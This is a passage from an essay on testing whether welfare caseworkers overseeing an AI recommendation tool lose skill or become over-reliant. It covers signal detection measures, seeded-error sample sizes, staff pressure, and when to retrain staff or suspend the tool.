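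Staff departures can hide a decline in the same way. Suppose ten caseworkers decide 80% of cases correctly without the system's help and ten others decide 60% correctly, for an average of 70%. If half of the weaker group leaves, the average rises to about 73%. Everyone who remains could then lose three percentage points, and the office's average would still be about 70%. The agency would notice the loss only if it followed the same people from one test to the next.

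### Telling reluctance from lost skill

These tests produce two main figures, the detection rate $D$ and the false override rate $F$. Signal detection theory, the method from the studies of rare targets, can combine them, with a wrong recommendation as the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. As before, $d'$ is caseworkers' sensitivity to wrong recommendations, and $c$ is how much evidence they want before they override.

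In this invented example, the tool errs in 10% of cases. The table gives the team's results in year one and two possible results for year four. In year one, $z(0.70)$ is about 0.524 and $z(0.05)$ is about −1.645. Their difference is $d'$, 2.17, and minus half their sum is $c$, 0.56. The last row assumes that every case has two possible outcomes.

| | Year one | Year four, more reluctant | Year four, less discerning |
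|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| False override rate | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 2.17 | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.56 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | 75 | 78 | 150 |

Both year-four teams catch 40% of the tool's errors, but for different reasons. The reluctant team overrides fewer recommendations, both good and bad. A change in its criterion alone would have lowered detection to about 47%, so reluctance accounts for most of the fall. The other team has lost much of its ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. If the tool makes 100 errors in every 1,000 cases, this team would do better to accept every recommendation.

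A regulator who looked only at override rates would worry about the reluctant team, whose rate has halved, when the less discerning team is the one to worry about. That team's rate has risen slightly, which the regulator might mistake for healthy independence.

The reluctant team makes only slightly more mistakes in total than it did in year one, but it now lets 60 wrong recommendations through per thousand cases instead of 30, and wrongly overrides 18 right ones instead of 45. More people therefore lose money they are owed if the recommendations are to suspend benefits, or receive money they aren't owed if the recommendations are to approve claims. The agency has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can say whether the team has become worse.

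A caseworker's $d'$ can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose a caseworker with the year-one rates starts accepting the recommendation without opening the file in 40% of cases. She now catches 42% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of right recommendations. Her $d'$ falls from 2.17 to 1.68, although she judges the files she reads as well as before. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several things that can stop people from noticing the signs of an error, including poorly designed screens, too little time, and deficits in attention, motivation or training. Only some of these would affect an unaided decision, so the agency needs the unaided tests to identify deskilling.

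Averaging caseworkers' rates causes a smaller problem. If one caseworker catches 90% of errors with 20% false overrides, and another catches 50% with 2%, each has a $d'$ of about 2.1, but their average rates give a $d'$ of only 1.75. A team can therefore seem to lose sensitivity when its members have only come to differ more in how cautious they are. Estimating each person's figures within a statistical model of the whole team avoids most of this problem.

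### Appropriate reliance

A caseworker relies on a tool appropriately if she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers often measure this by recording people's decisions before and after they see the tool's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial mistakes that she corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially correct answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong.

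Unlike $d'$ and $c$, these measures directly show how much the recommendation changes her mind. An agency could collect them by asking her for a provisional decision on some cases before showing her the recommendation. The EDPS mentions this as a way to detect automation bias in work that isn't urgent.

However, a caseworker's relative self-reliance can hold steady while their unaided accuracy falls, as in the earlier example, so an agency has to report both relative self-reliance and the accuracy of the provisional decisions.

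Relative self-reliance is also slow to measure from ordinary work. If the tool errs in 10% of cases and the caseworker would get about 70% of those right unaided, only about 7% of her cases count towards the measure. She would need to decide more than 1,400 ordinary cases to provide 100 that count.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose an agency wants to know whether its detection rate has fallen from 70% to 50%. It wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall that large, and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there has been none. For proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of seeded errors it needs in each period is

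$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To detect a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of seeded errors caught, the agency needs about 93 seeded errors in each period. If each caseworker gets one a week, a team of twenty would provide that many in under five weeks, but a single caseworker would take almost two years, and her skill could have changed again by then. Detecting a smaller fall, from 70% to 60%, takes about 356 errors in each period.

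Measuring false overrides also requires correct recommendations. Detecting a rise in false overrides from 5% to 10% takes about 435 correct recommendations in each period. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which isn't quite true when one person gives several answers or several people see the same file, so the real numbers will usually be somewhat higher.

Airport data show how much evidence it takes to judge individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences and not chance. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for one person. If a test has reliability $r_1$, an agency has to make it longer by a factor of

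$$k = \frac{r_2(1-r_1)}{r_1(1-r_2)}$$

to reach reliability $r_2$. On average over the eight half-years they studied, a screener had to see 125 images in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The numbers rose over time because most screeners came to score so highly that the images no longer told them apart. In the last half-year, none of them saw enough images to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

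Few welfare agencies could show each caseworker 481 false files in six months. With fewer files, they can measure a team's competence well but an individual's only roughly, so a caseworker's score is better suited to discussing her work with her than to deciding whether she keeps her job.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. An agency that tests every quarter for four years makes 16 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 56%. The agency could reduce this risk by waiting for two bad results in a row before it takes any expensive step.

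### Harm to claimants and pressure on staff

The strongest ethical objection is to tests on real people. A wrong recommendation planted in a live claim could leave someone unable to pay their rent, so testers should seed errors only in invented files. Hiding the tool's recommendations is easier to defend, because nobody knows in advance whether the tool helps, and caseworkers decided every claim without it before the launch. But if good evidence shows that the tool prevents serious harm, as one may have done in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial, the agency should test unaided judgement another way, such as by using closed files or showing the score only after the team has recorded its first view.

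When expert reviewers find that a caseworker wrongly suspended a payment, the agency has a duty to the claimant to restore it, not just count the error in its statistics.

Staff may reasonably see all this as surveillance. A log of which documents someone opened, and for how long, could easily become a productivity target. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. American screeners complained that parts of their annual test made them anxious and affected their performance. In 2015 the government split the test into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs. Pass rates then rose, which could mean that the earlier scores had been too low or that the test had become easier.

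An agency could limit the pressure by reporting results for teams, sharing individual results only with the caseworker and a trainer, and keeping them out of pay decisions. Staff would also benefit from the feedback. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, even after the researchers improved the screen they worked with. The group was small and the job was low-stakes, but many caseworkers are also unsure whether their corrections matter, and they would at least learn from test cases when they had been right.

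### Disputed answers and inflated scores

Experts may disagree about whether an asylum applicant is telling the truth or a family needs an investigation. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that some legal aims have no clear right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at once. The agency could test caseworkers only on files on which several experts agreed independently, but those tend to be the easy ones, so the results would overstate caseworkers' competence.

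When experts disagree about the right decision, a test can ask a narrower question. In the invented asylum case described earlier, experts might never agree on whether to believe the applicant, but they could all agree that the summary left out an important fact, the police visit to her brother. A test could ask whether the caseworker found that fact, without marking the final decision. For decisions that involve more discretion, experts could define a range of acceptable outcomes and count only decisions outside it as errors.

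Managers whose offices do badly on the tests may be tempted to make them easier or to warn staff. In 2015 the American government hired a contractor to repeat covert tests of screeners at 40 airports where local officials had run them before. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier results had probably overstated their performance. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, staff had struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

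Somebody outside the office should therefore choose the cases and hold the answers. The ICO's *Human review*, a toolkit for auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. It does not explain how to run one, but an outside auditor could use seeded files.

Data can also go missing without anyone cheating. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of American airports reported no results from fictional threat images. Officials had switched the images off on some new machines because the software was incompatible, and on some old machines staff had not uploaded the results, which had to be done by hand. The government had no process for noticing the gaps. An agency planning to compare year five with year one has to check every month that results are arriving, and keep them much longer than the six months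 that the AI Act requires for logs.

### When to retrain, practise or suspend the tool

Langer, Lazar and Baum do not specify how often an organisation should repeat its tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new one. Skill may fade fastest in the first year, so it makes sense to test every three months at first and at least once a year after that. If an update changes the tool's errors, the organisation should test supervisors on new seeded cases, because experience of the old errors may no longer help.

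An agency's response should depend on which results have changed. If it sends everyone on a course in benefit rules whenever the detection rate falls, it will waste much of the money, because the course won't help caseworkers who know the rules but are afraid to override the system.

| Results compared with the baseline | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy steady, criterion higher | Reluctance to override | Reduce the blame and paperwork that overrides bring |
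| Unaided accuracy steady, files unopened | Inattention or lack of time | Smaller caseloads, rotation, more feedback |
| Unaided accuracy lower among all staff | Skill decay | Retraining, then regular unaided cases |
| Unaided accuracy lower among recruits only | Lost training ground | Months of unaided work before they use the tool |
| Good decisions on complete files, but many missed omissions | Information that caseworkers can't see | Change the tool or restore access to the source |

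Retraining should include examples of the tool's own failures, since the EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The agency then has to test supervisors on new examples, and again some months later, because a good score on the last day of a course doesn't show that the skill will last. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors to protect their attention, and working practices that preserve their knowledge of the field. Regularly deciding cases without the system would preserve that knowledge more directly than a yearly course.

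Suspending the tool is sensible when caseworkers make worse decisions with it than without it, allowing for how serious each kind of mistake is. In the worked example, the less discerning team gets 150 of every thousand decisions wrong with the tool. If the team gets only 120 per thousand wrong in the unaided sample, where caseworkers see no recommendation, and the mistakes are equally serious, the agency should switch the tool off while it finds out why. It should also suspend the tool, whatever the scores, if reviewers discover a serious error that nobody could detect from the file.

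But if the same caseworkers now get 250 in every thousand wrong without the tool, suspending it would harm more people than leaving it on. The ICO advises organisations to have a fallback, such as returning to manual processing, but that works only if enough staff can still do the job manually. An agency should therefore set its thresholds before launch. It should start unaided practice at the first confirmed fall in unaided accuracy, while it still has people who can decide cases without the tool and teach others to.
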